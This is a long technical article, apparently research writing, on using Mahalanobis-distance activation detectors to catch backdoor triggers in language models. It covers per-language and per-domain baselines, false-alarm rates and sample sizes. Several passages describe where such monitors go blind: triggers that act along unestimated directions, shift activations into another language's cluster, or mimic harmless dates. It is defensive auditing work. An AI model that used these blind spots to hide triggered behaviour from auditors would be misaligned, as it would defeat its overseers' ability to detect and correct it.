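# Separate baselines for each language, domain and format in activation anomaly detection

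## What does an activation anomaly detector measure, and why does harmless text set it off?

An activation anomaly detector is a statistical screen that compares a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on a new input with its activations on a set of ordinary inputs. It raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Its main use is to catch hidden behaviour. A model can act normally on almost every input but behave very differently, such as by answering requests it would otherwise refuse, when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic or a language. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, examined models whose triggers included a literal deployment tag, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* and a tone of obsession with Harry Potter.

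These detectors also flag harmless text. A question in Swahili, a block of code or a prompt in an odd template can score as high as a triggered input because the set of ordinary inputs contained few examples like it. One remedy is to sort the ordinary inputs into groups and compute separate statistics for each. Whether that helps depends on what the detector measures.

### The auditor and the reference set

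*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a common version of the problem facing someone who has downloaded a finished model and wants to know whether it is safe to use. An attacker has trained a hidden behaviour into the model and published the model on a third-party platform. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the training details, has no trusted clean model to compare with, and has only a private set of clean data.

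Those clean data are the reference set, which consists of inputs that the auditor takes to be ordinary. Their activations define what the detector treats as normal. A sample of real user prompts is a typical choice. For a related detector that compares two models, Haselhorst and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position. It contains d numbers, where d is 4,096 in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B.

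A single prompt therefore yields thousands of activations, and the auditor has to choose which to use. The usual choice is to read them at the last token of the prompt, because information from all the earlier tokens can reach it and the model produces the first word of its reply from there. Haselhorst and colleagues read activations at this point and note that the detector may miss a behaviour that the model only starts computing during the reply. In their tests, however, models that acted on the trigger several tokens into the reply still stood out at the end of the prompt.

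Choosing a layer is harder. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) computed a score at every layer and found that the best layer depended on the type of attack, which the defender does not know in advance. It therefore put the layers' scores on a common scale and took the largest. *DUP* (2025) instead combines the scores of several selected layers.

### The basic detector, step by step

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the plain version on language models. Run the reference set through the model and store the activation of each input at the chosen layer. Average these vectors to get the mean, μ. Then compute the covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table that records how widely the activations spread in each direction and which entries rise and fall together. For a new input with activation x, the score is the squared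 Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent form that is easier to read. Take the principal directions of the reference set, meaning the uncorrelated axes along which it varies. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th axis and yᵢ the distance of the new activation from the mean along that axis. Then

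D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

A displacement of 5 units adds 0.25 to the score along an axis with variance 100 and 2,500 along an axis with variance 0.01.

D² is also the ordinary squared distance from the mean after whitening, which divides each yᵢ by its standard deviation √λᵢ so that the reference set has unit variance in every direction and no correlations.

Whitening matters because the variance in activations is concentrated in a few axes. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that, on prompts from six simple tasks, 30 axes out of several thousand carried 40–90% of the variance. Those axes would dominate any distance computed without whitening. Whitening gives all axes equal weight, and the thousands of low-variance axes can then provide most of the detection signal.

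Kamoi and Kobayashi showed this on an image classifier, using pictures from a different dataset as anomalies. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so chance is 0.5. In a version of the detector with one mean per image class, the nine axes of largest variance gave an AUROC of 0.88, while the other 503 gave 0.94, as good as all 512 together.

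What remains is the threshold. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, D² on ordinary inputs would average d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). For Llama-3.1-8B that is 4,096, give or take 91. Real activations are not so well behaved, so the safer method is to count. Set aside some harmless inputs that played no part in fitting μ and Σ, score them, and put the threshold where only a chosen share, say 1%, lies above it. (Inputs that did take part in the fit pulled the mean and covariance towards themselves, and they score too low.)

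The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, and the sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs that raise one at the same threshold.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tests another kind of trigger detector, follows this routine on a small scale. It uses 50 clean prompts to set a threshold with a target false-positive rate of 5%, and 50 different ones to check it. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 30%, but too few to establish a very low rate, because a detector with a true rate of nearly 6% would still have about one chance in twenty of raising no alarm.

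### An unusual input or an unusual computation

A high D² means only that an activation is far from the reference set relative to that set's own spread. The distance could have two quite different causes.

The original idea, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed in 2022, was more ambitious than measuring a distance. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the predicted picture contains a diamond because the diamond is still there. In a burglary, the model might predict an identical picture for a different reason, which is that the thief has tampered with the cameras.

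ARC wanted to explain how a model normally arrives at such a prediction, then test on each new input whether that explanation still holds. It distinguished this from ordinary outlier detection because a mechanistic anomaly occurs when the model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input itself is innocuous. A bizarre input that the model processes in its usual way is not a mechanistic anomaly.

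Nobody has a general method for writing down such explanations for a large model, so practical detectors look for statistical traces of the odd computation. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that many general-purpose methods, including those that fit Gaussians to activations, assume that an anomalous mechanism leaves a detectable pattern in activation space. That may well be true in a given case, but an activation also encodes the input's language, subject and layout, and D² adds up all the differences, whatever their source.

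Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on models that answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. A detector could do well by picking up only the unfamiliar name. When they used many names for each role, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

Harmless inputs may also differ from the reference set. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used easy questions for reference and hard ones for evaluation, because in practice an auditor may have trusted data only for the easy cases.

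### Why a language can outweigh a trigger

The language of a text is one of the easiest features to detect in a model's activations. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that, in six multilingual models, simple classifiers could identify the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) controlled for topic by giving models the same content in several languages, and the final-layer activations still formed tight clusters, one per language. Position along a single principal axis was enough to tell two languages apart with 96% to 100% accuracy.

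Removing language information from the activations before scoring may be difficult. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) ran the same maths problems in eleven languages through four models and read the activations at the last prompt token, so that any difference between two versions of a problem came from translation. Part of that difference lay along the models' high-variance axes, and part lay outside them. Even after removing the directions estimated to carry language, the paper found that a newly trained classifier could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time. A classifier can rely on very small remaining differences, so this does not prove that D² would stay high. But whitening magnifies small differences in directions where the reference set varies little.

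A fixed threshold can fail badly under shifts like these. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, put the same questions to Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and measured its default replies along the direction in activation space that separates ordinary assistant behaviour from role-play. With a threshold calibrated on English, the default state in all 30 other languages fell on the wrong side, and the languages with the least text on the web tended to be furthest past the threshold. The study measured a single direction rather than a full D², but the model was behaving normally in every language. Rarity cannot fully explain the result, because even Chinese fell on the wrong side, and Chinese is not a rare language for a model built in China.

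Format can do the same with far less text. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) studied the date that many chat systems automatically insert before the user's message. They trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B to flag harmful prompts, and set the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. Changing only the date, to 1963, raised the false alarm rate to 10–12% on average across the later layers, and to 35% at one layer. Unlike a Mahalanobis detector, these classifiers learned from labelled examples, but both methods use fixed thresholds.

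Rarity still makes matters worse. Suppose one language makes up a share p of the reference set, and its activations have the same spread as the rest but a different centre. Including it pulls μ towards that centre and stretches Σ in that direction, and both effects lower its scores. However far away the centre is, the average D² of the language's inputs can then exceed the normal value by at most about (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for a 10% share, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

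In the idealised Gaussian case with d = 4,096, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is about 213 above the average score. A language that makes up 10% of the reference set is therefore nearly safe from extra false alarms. A language with a 1% share could trigger a false alarm on roughly one input in ten, and one with a 0.1% share on practically every input. If a language is missing from the reference set, there is no limit on how far its scores can rise.

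A trigger, by contrast, may change a few words without changing the language, subject or layout. The distance it moves the activation matters only relative to the spread of normal activations. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that detection performance closely tracked the distance between the centres of the normal and anomalous activations, divided by the total variance.

Some triggers may produce an even weaker signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that makes a model switch into French. Classifiers trained to detect French recognised natural French text at every layer, but they detected almost no French in triggered text between layers 17 and 26. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced language-switching triggers to components that also handle the output language of ordinary text, so the computation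 behind a trigger need not look unusual. Neither paper measured D², but their results suggest that an auditor's detector could flag harmless French text and miss the trigger that switches the model into French.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an auditor screens one million prompts, of which ten contain the trigger, using a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches nine of the ten, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless prompts. Someone has to review about 1,100 alarms for each prompt found that contains the trigger.

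Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a detector that caught every trigger would add only one more correct alarm and leave the false ones in place. For one alarm in ten to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. These figures apply only if the million prompts contain the trigger. ARC treats the search for a hidden behaviour in a model "at rest", with no triggered input to examine, as a separate and much harder problem.

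The false alarms are spread unevenly across strata, which are groups of inputs that share a language, domain or format. Suppose 2% of the million prompts belong to rare strata with a false-positive rate of 25%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is still about 1%, but about half of the roughly 10,000 false alarms come from that 2% of prompts.

A false-positive rate of 25% is plausible. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors that look for malicious instructions in the text itself, found that a simple word-frequency classifier wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal documents. A reviewer who gets thousands of false alarms about legal documents will soon stop reading alarms about them.

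AUROC can hide all of this. It averages over harmless inputs, so a stratum with 2% of them can lower it by at most 0.02. Suppose triggered prompts score higher than common harmless prompts 99% of the time and never score higher than the rare ones. The AUROC is then 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97, which looks excellent. Yet any threshold low enough to catch even one triggered prompt also flags all 20,000 harmless prompts in the rare strata. To see the problem, the auditor has to measure the false-positive rate for each stratum at the threshold they plan to use.

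The natural response is to judge each stratum against its own baseline (its own mean, covariance, stored neighbours or threshold), so that Swahili text counts as unusual only if it is unusual for Swahili. The auditor wants fewer alarms on harmless rare text without creating a blind spot there. These aims conflict because any feature that distinguishes a stratum can also serve as a trigger. Zahran and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models with dates as triggers. A baseline that accepts odd dates as normal would not have flagged the harmless prompts dated 1963, but it could also miss a trigger that is itself an odd date.

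## What changes when each language or domain gets its own mean and covariance?

If the auditor has unlimited reference data and knows every input's stratum, every mean and covariance is exact, and only the geometry of the activations matters. Giving each stratum its own baseline should then reduce false alarms in a rare language. It can also make triggers easier to catch, because a single baseline for all languages can make activations that fall in the gaps between them look normal.

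### Two sources of spread

Let stratum s make up a share pₛ of the reference set, with mean μₛ and covariance Σₛ. The covariance Σ of the whole set around the overall mean μ splits exactly into two parts:

Σ = W + B

W = p₁Σ₁ + p₂Σ₂ + …

B = p₁(μ₁ − μ)(μ₁ − μ)ᵀ + p₂(μ₂ − μ)(μ₂ − μ)ᵀ + …

W is the average covariance within the strata, and B is the covariance of the stratum means. The split works because an input's deviation from μ is its deviation from its own stratum's mean plus that mean's deviation from μ. Multiplying this sum by its own transpose and averaging over inputs gives W plus B, because the cross terms average to zero. This holds even if the activations aren't Gaussian.

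Whitening with the pooled covariance Σ divides by both the ordinary variation among Swahili prompts and the distance between Swahili and English. Only the within-language covariance W is relevant to whether a prompt is unusual for its language.

The means of S strata differ along at most S − 1 directions, so B affects at most that many. With eleven languages, that is at most ten directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

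### Three detectors

The split suggests three ways to score an activation x from stratum s.

- Pooled: D² = (x − μ)ᵀ (W + B)⁻¹ (x − μ)
- Tied: D² = (x − μₛ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − μₛ)
- Per-stratum: D² = (x − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (x − μₛ)

The pooled version is the basic detector. The tied version gives each stratum its own mean but measures distance with the average within-stratum covariance. The per-stratum version gives each stratum its own mean and covariance.

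The tied version comes from image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fitted one mean per image class and one covariance shared by all classes, then scored each new image by its distance from the nearest class mean. The covariance was shared for a theoretical reason, which is that if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the probability of each class given the features has the same form as the softmax layer at the end of an ordinary classifier. A network trained with such a layer might well have features distributed this way.

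With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal pictures from CIFAR-100, the method caught 90.9% of pictures from a different dataset, while the best earlier method caught 45.6%. To add a new class, Lee and colleagues only had to compute its mean and update the shared covariance. An auditor could add a language in the same way.

The tied version is still in use. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) builds a leading image detector on it and explains why it suits image classes so well: training a classifier pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster around the class mean. Language models aren't trained to sort their inputs by language, so their strata may be much less tightly clustered.

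*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the per-stratum version, with a separate mean and covariance for each action a game-playing agent could take. If the data are Gaussian, ordinary scores then follow the same chi-squared distribution in every stratum. An auditor can therefore use one threshold and get the same false-positive rate in each stratum, which the pooled and tied versions don't guarantee.

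### Two languages on one axis

Suppose two languages each have a standard deviation of 1 along a single axis, with means 10 apart. If the rarer language makes up a fraction p of the reference set, the pooled variance along that axis is 1 + 100p(1 − p).

When the rare language's share is 1%, the pooled variance is 1.99 and the rare language's mean lies 9.9 from the overall mean. An input at the centre of that language scores 9.9²/1.99, or about 49. A threshold of 8 would flag fewer than one common-language input in 10,000 and practically every rare-language one. If the auditor sets the threshold to flag 1% of all harmless inputs, almost all the flagged inputs will be in the rare language. With the rare language's own mean and variance, the same central input scores 0, and the language's inputs average 1, as the common language's do.

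If each language has the same amount of data, the pooled variance rises to 26, the centre of each language scores 25/26 = 0.96, and the false alarms disappear. More data therefore appears to solve the problem.

If a trigger shifts activations by 4 units along this axis, it adds 16 to the average score measured from the stratum's own mean. With the pooled baseline, it adds only 16/26, or about 0.6, averaged over both languages. If the trigger pushes an input from the centre of one language towards the other, the input's pooled score drops from 0.96 to 0.04, so it looks more ordinary than before. A point halfway between the languages gets a pooled score of zero, although it is five standard deviations from either language's mean.

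Comparing average scores slightly exaggerates the damage from pooling, because pooling also lowers the threshold. If the data are Gaussian and each detector's threshold flags 1% of harmless inputs, separate baselines catch about 92% of the triggered inputs and the pooled baseline about 48%. The pooled baseline catches nearly all of the triggered inputs pushed away from the other language and almost none of those pushed towards it.

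| Share of the rarer language | Pooled variance | Pooled score at the rarer language's centre | Average rise from a shift of 4, pooled | Average rise from a shift of 4, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 49 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 91 | 14.5 | 16 |

If an auditor responds to false alarms by collecting more Swahili data but keeps a single baseline, the results shift toward the upper rows of this table. Swahili prompts raise fewer alarms, but triggers that act along the axis between Swahili and English become harder to detect. Separate baselines avoid this trade-off.

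### Where the gain in sensitivity stops

In the example, the trigger shifts activations along exactly the axis that separates the languages. In general, a shift δ adds δᵀ(W + B)⁻¹δ to the average pooled score and δᵀW⁻¹δ to the average tied score. The tied increase is never smaller, and the two are equal if the shift, after whitening with W, is at right angles to every difference between stratum means. With eleven languages, these differences span only ten of the 4,096 dimensions, so a trigger that moves activations in an unrelated direction is about as easy to detect with one mean as with eleven.

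A rise of 16 is also small compared with the full score's normal fluctuation of about 91. All three detectors would probably miss a trigger that moved activations by four standard deviations along only one axis.

One result counts against separate baselines. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class means in their image detector with a single mean, keeping one covariance for all the data, and it performed almost as well as before. Ten class means can differ along at most nine of 512 axes, and the detector already relied mostly on the remaining axes, which may explain the result. The result is less relevant to false alarms, because standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10 have equal numbers of pictures in every class. A test on them can't show whether separate baselines reduce false alarms for rare classes.

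The same geometry is a reason not to use the relative Mahalanobis distance, a popular variant that subtracts the pooled score from the tied one. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found that it beat the plain tied score in most tests on vision models. But the two scores are identical outside the directions in which the stratum means differ, so the subtraction cancels them there. The means of a thousand image classes can differ in hundreds of directions, while those of eleven languages differ in only ten. A trigger that moved the activation in any other direction would not change the relative score.

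Separate baselines can also fail if the trigger moves an input's activations all the way into another stratum. In the two-language example, a detector that uses the nearest mean, as Lee and colleagues' does, would give a shift of 10 a score of zero. A detector that identifies the language from the text would still measure the distance from the original language's mean, so the shift would add 100 to the score.

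### How far apart are languages in real models?

Giving each language its own mean makes sense if an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the language and a part that depends on the meaning. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) tested this in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, using multilingual BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words. They averaged the sentence representations in each of 73 languages and subtracted that average from each representation in the language. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the language from 96% to 85%.

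The languages had different means, but removing them left much of the difference between languages. Once every language has the same mean, a classifier can only be using differences in the spread or shape of each language's activations.

Current text-generating models also have language offsets. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines a language's offset as its mean activation at a layer minus the average of all the languages' means. It computes these means on translations of the same texts, so differences in subject largely cancel. An auditor's Swahili and English prompts will usually be about different things, so means computed from them will include some of that difference.

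These offsets affect the model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took activations for 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and picked the principal axis along which the two languages were the most standard deviations apart (the quantity set to 10 in the example above). With English prompts, a strong push along this axis at layer 18 of the small model Qwen 3.5-2B made 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 3% for an equally large push in a random direction.

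A hidden behaviour that switched languages with a push like this would act along one of the axes that B inflates, where separate baselines improve sensitivity most. The language-switching triggers described earlier seem to take a less direct route through the middle layers, so the benefit might appear only at some layers.

The choice of layer matters for harmless text too. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) used several methods to locate language-specific information in Aya-Expanse-8B, and with every method found it concentrated in the later layers. One of these methods, the Fisher ratio, compares the separation between groups with the spread within them, much as the comparison of B with W does here. The paper's results suggest that a pooled baseline would cause more trouble in that model's later layers than in its earlier ones.

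Translating a text changes its activations by more than a constant offset. Punglia and colleagues measured how much of the difference between translations of new maths problems lay in the ten directions along which their eleven language means differed. The share was lowest in the middle layers of their four models, at 24% to 45%. Most of the difference in those layers must therefore vary from problem to problem, and subtracting a mean can't remove it. This variation needn't cause false alarms, since it becomes part of the within-stratum covariance, but it may make that covariance different for each language.

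Instead of using separate means, the auditor could delete from every activation the directions in which the language means differ, so that the detector would not need to know an input's language. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared this with subtracting each language's mean, testing how well sentences could be matched to their translations in 36 languages. With multilingual BERT, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 39.6% after subtraction and to 44.6% after deletion. For trigger detection, though, deletion has a drawback. The pooled baseline already weakens evidence along these directions when every language has the same amount of data, and deletion removes all of it, including any left by a trigger.

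Another shortcut, keeping only the highest-variance axes before fitting the baselines, can leave an auditor with baselines that barely distinguish the languages. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) kept enough axes to cover 98% of the variance and fitted a Gaussian to each of ten languages. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where the languages overlapped most, two axes covered that much, and on those axes 90% of tokens fitted some other language's Gaussian better than their own. The information about language was largely in the axes they had dropped.

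Other models behave very differently. In XGLM-4.5B, Holmström and colleagues needed 1,702 axes to capture 98% of the variance, and only 3% of tokens fitted another language better than their own.

### When is a separate mean enough?

A separate mean is enough if the strata have the same covariance, but with thousands of dimensions the match has to be very close. The average tied score in stratum s is the trace of W⁻¹Σₛ, where W is the shared covariance and Σₛ is the stratum's own. Along the axes that whiten W, this trace is the sum of the stratum's variances, each divided by the shared variance, so small excesses on many axes add up.

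Suppose a stratum has 5% more variance than W in every direction. With d = 4,096, its average score is 4,301 instead of 4,096. The 1% threshold in the idealised Gaussian case is about 4,309, so nearly half of the stratum's harmless inputs trigger false alarms. Even 1% more variance triples the stratum's false-positive rate, from 1% to about 3%. Scores on real activations vary more than the Gaussian formula predicts, which makes these errors smaller but probably doesn't eliminate them.

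*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) provides the best evidence that languages have similar covariances. The researchers computed the mean and main directions of variation for each of 88 languages in XLM-R, another fill-in-the-blank model. Projecting one language's activations onto another language's directions badly damaged the model's predictions. The damage in the middle layers was only moderate when they first shifted the second language's directions to pass through the first language's mean.

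Chang and colleagues also compared the covariances directly. In layers six to eleven, the average difference between two languages was no bigger than the effect of rotating the axes by five degrees, or of scaling the spread along each axis up or down by a factor of 1.6. That is still a large difference for D², although they reasonably call the covariances surprisingly similar. If half of a stratum's variances were 1.6 times the shared values and the other half were smaller by the same factor, its average score would rise by 11%. At d = 4,096 that is about 460 points, more than twice the gap between the average score and the 1% threshold.

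*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) gives newer but weaker evidence that languages have similar covariances. It estimated how many principal axes are needed to describe each layer's activations, using five English collections and one Chinese one. Across layers, the Chinese and English estimates had correlations of at least 0.94, about as high as those between the English collections. But this compares only the number of axes, and two languages could have the same number while varying along quite different axes.

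Other results suggest that the spread of activations differs between languages. *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capability of LLMs and LVLMs through Representation Engineering* (2025) plotted activations from Qwen2.5-7B along the axis separating English from other languages, and found English and Chinese much more tightly clustered than the rest. If the same holds on other axes, the tied detector will score harmless text in the rarer languages too high, even when it measures that text from its own language's mean. This is because W weights each stratum by its share of the reference set, so the common, compact languages dominate it.

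The pattern also depends on the layer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) counted the axes needed to cover 95% of each language's variation in Llama 3 8B. The number was relatively low in the first and last few layers, especially for Japanese and Korean.

Topics may differ even more than languages do. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divided the activations of Gemma-2-2B into local regions, each with its own centre and its own directions of variation. Activations in a region about sleep varied along directions related to sleep disorders and to waking, while those in a region about continents varied along directions that distinguished places such as Africa and South-East Asia. If the covariance is averaged over both regions, variation between parts of the world counts as normal in a text about insomnia. These regions are much smaller than a stratum such as "medical text", so whole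 domains could differ less than the regions do.

Giving a stratum its own covariance solves all of this, but it can raise or lower sensitivity. Suppose the shared variance on some axis is 1 and a loosely clustered stratum has a variance of 9. Under the tied detector, harmless inputs from that stratum score an average of 9 on the axis, and a trigger shift of 4 adds 16. Using the stratum's own covariance lowers the average to 1, but the same shift then adds only 1.8. In a compact stratum with a variance of 0.25, the shift adds 64 when the stratum has its own covariance. Separate covariances therefore improve sensitivity in compact strata and reduce it in loose ones, and if the Qwen result is typical, many rare languages are loose.

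The auditor can check whether a separate mean is enough by scoring held-out harmless inputs from each stratum with a shared covariance and comparing the average scores. If the averages differ clearly, the covariances differ. Similar averages are less conclusive, because higher variance along some axes can offset lower variance along others.

### Differences in vector length

One common difference in covariance has a cheap remedy. If a stratum's activations are all 20% longer than the others but otherwise arranged in the same way, every variance is 44% larger and the mean is 20% further from the origin. L2 normalisation divides each activation by its length:

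x̂ = x / ‖x‖

The auditor normalises every vector in the reference set to length 1 before computing the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input before scoring it. This removes differences in length between the vectors.

Müller and Hein (2025) proposed this for the tied detector in *Mahalanobis++* after noticing that the detector worked very well on some image models and poorly on others. The lengths of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors should vary little, but in the models where the detector did poorly, lengths varied a lot both within and between classes. Longer vectors got higher scores whether or not the image was anomalous.

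They also measured how far each class's variance departed from the shared one. In SwinV2-B, an image model, normalisation reduced the typical departure from about 50% to about 35%. It also spread false alarms more evenly. When the detector flagged 5% of normal pictures, the alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and from 728 after it. An auditor would hope to see a similar change across languages, although normalisation left much of the unevenness in place.

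Normalisation also improved detection. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the share of anomalous pictures that passed as normal fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 models. Detection improved in all but three models, and Müller and Hein found that in two of those three, the lengths had not been a problem before normalisation.

Janiak and colleagues generalised the method by dividing by ‖x‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the activations unchanged and β = 1 is ordinary normalisation. The best value of β varied a lot between models and datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar dependence when they filtered image features before scoring them. Keeping the main directions of the whole dataset helped convolutional networks, while keeping the main directions of the predicted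 class helped fine-tuned vision transformers. Both results are reasons for an auditor to test more than one setting on a language model, since neither establishes which one suits it.

Normalisation can't correct for a stratum whose activations vary along different axes from the others, and it doesn't change the angles between activations from different languages. It also removes differences in length, so the normalised score would not change if a trigger made activations longer or shorter without changing their direction.

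## How many samples does each language or domain need?

The comparison of pooled, tied and per-stratum baselines assumed exact means and covariances, but the auditor has to estimate them from samples, and a rare language has few. In a reference set of 10,000 chatbot prompts, about the number Haselhorst and colleagues used, a language with a 1% share contributes 100 prompts. That is roughly enough to estimate a mean, but estimating a full covariance at d = 4,096 requires more than 100,000.

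Using many tokens from each prompt doesn't make up for having too few prompts. Activations from one prompt share its topic, wording and layout, so a thousand of them carry far less information than a thousand from separate prompts.

### Why the covariance needs more samples than dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along every axis, so every estimated variance must be above zero. But n activations can vary along at most n − 1 directions, just as two points always lie on a single line. With 1,000 Swahili prompts, at least 3,097 of the 4,096 estimated variances are zero, although Swahili text surely varies in those directions too. The covariance matrix then has no inverse. An inverse can exist only if n is at least d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions.

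Software often uses a pseudoinverse instead, which ignores the directions with zero variance. A trigger that moved the activation only in those directions would not change the score. The scores of the fitting prompts also become useless as a guide, because in general they all equal (n − 1)²/n for n prompts, whatever the prompts contain. For 1,000 prompts, that is about 998.

With slightly more than d samples, the inverse covariance matrix exists but is very inaccurate. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 5,000 samples range from about 0.009 to 3.6. The overestimates do limited harm, but dividing by 0.009 multiplies a squared displacement by more than 100. With 50,000 samples, the estimates still range from 0.51 to 1.65.

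### How far the score of a harmless input rises

For Gaussian data, the expected squared distance of a new harmless input is

E[D²] = (n² − 1)d / (n(n − d − 2))

This formula combines two errors. The estimated mean is slightly off, which multiplies the expected score by 1 + 1/n. The inverse of the estimated covariance is too large on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), and this causes nearly all of the increase in the expected score.

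With n samples in d dimensions, the score is too high by a factor of about n/(n − d). This factor doesn't depend on the true covariance, because D² rescales every axis. It is therefore the same for real activations, where a few axes carry most of the variance. With twice as many samples as dimensions, the score is twice what it should be, and with ten times as many it is still 11% too high.

The auditor can't detect the problem from the average score of the prompts used for fitting, because that average is exactly d(n − 1)/n, or almost exactly d, however bad the estimate is. The table shows the results at d = 4,096 if the auditor sets the threshold to flag 1% of the fitting prompts.

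| Prompts used for fitting | Average score of fitting prompts | Average score of new harmless prompts | New harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,095 | 22,700 | practically all |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 | practically all |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 4,460 | 94% |
| 190,000 | 4,096 | 4,190 | 10% |
| 500,000 | 4,096 | 4,130 | 3% |

Even the basic detector with one pooled baseline fails this test at 10,000 prompts. Separate covariances make the problem worse because they divide the same prompts among many strata. They also make the error differ between strata. If English has 50,000 prompts and Swahili has 5,000, harmless prompts score about 4,460 on average in English and about 22,700 in Swahili. Any single threshold high enough to accept harmless Swahili prompts will therefore accept almost anything in English.

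Setting each threshold on held-out prompts brings the false-positive rate back to its target, including in Swahili, but it doesn't remove the noise in the covariance estimate, which makes harmless scores vary more. For large n and d, the rise in score that a trigger causes, measured in standard deviations of the harmless scores, is multiplied by √(1 − d/n). That factor is 0.96 with 50,000 prompts and 0.43 with 5,000. If a trigger would raise the score by four standard deviations with the exact covariance, a detector using that covariance and a 1% false-positive rate would catch it more than 90% of the time. At the same false-positive rate, a detector fitted on 5,000 prompts would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

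### Estimating fewer numbers

A full covariance at d = 4,096 contains 8.4 million separate numbers. Each remedy reduces how many of them must be estimated from the stratum's own data by assuming something about the rest. For each remedy, the table gives the number of samples at which estimation error raises the average harmless score by one standard deviation. At that point, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs flags about 10%. The figures are for Gaussian data that satisfy the assumption in the last column.

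| What the stratum's own data determine | Samples needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45 | All strata have the same covariance |
| Mean and one overall scale | 45 | Covariances differ only in size |
| Mean and each coordinate's variance | 140 | Coordinates are uncorrelated |
| Mean and covariance on 256 axes | 3,200 | The trigger acts on those axes |
| Mean and full covariance | 190,000 | None beyond Gaussian data |

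The first row is the tied detector. If the auditor knows the shared covariance, estimating the mean from n prompts raises the average score by d/n. With 100 prompts, this adds 41 points and raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 3%, while with 1,000 prompts the effect is negligible. A mean based on only 100 prompts is also easier to contaminate with triggered ones. Estimating the shared covariance still takes a lot of data, but every stratum contributes to it, and errors in the estimate inflate the scores of all strata by about the same factor.

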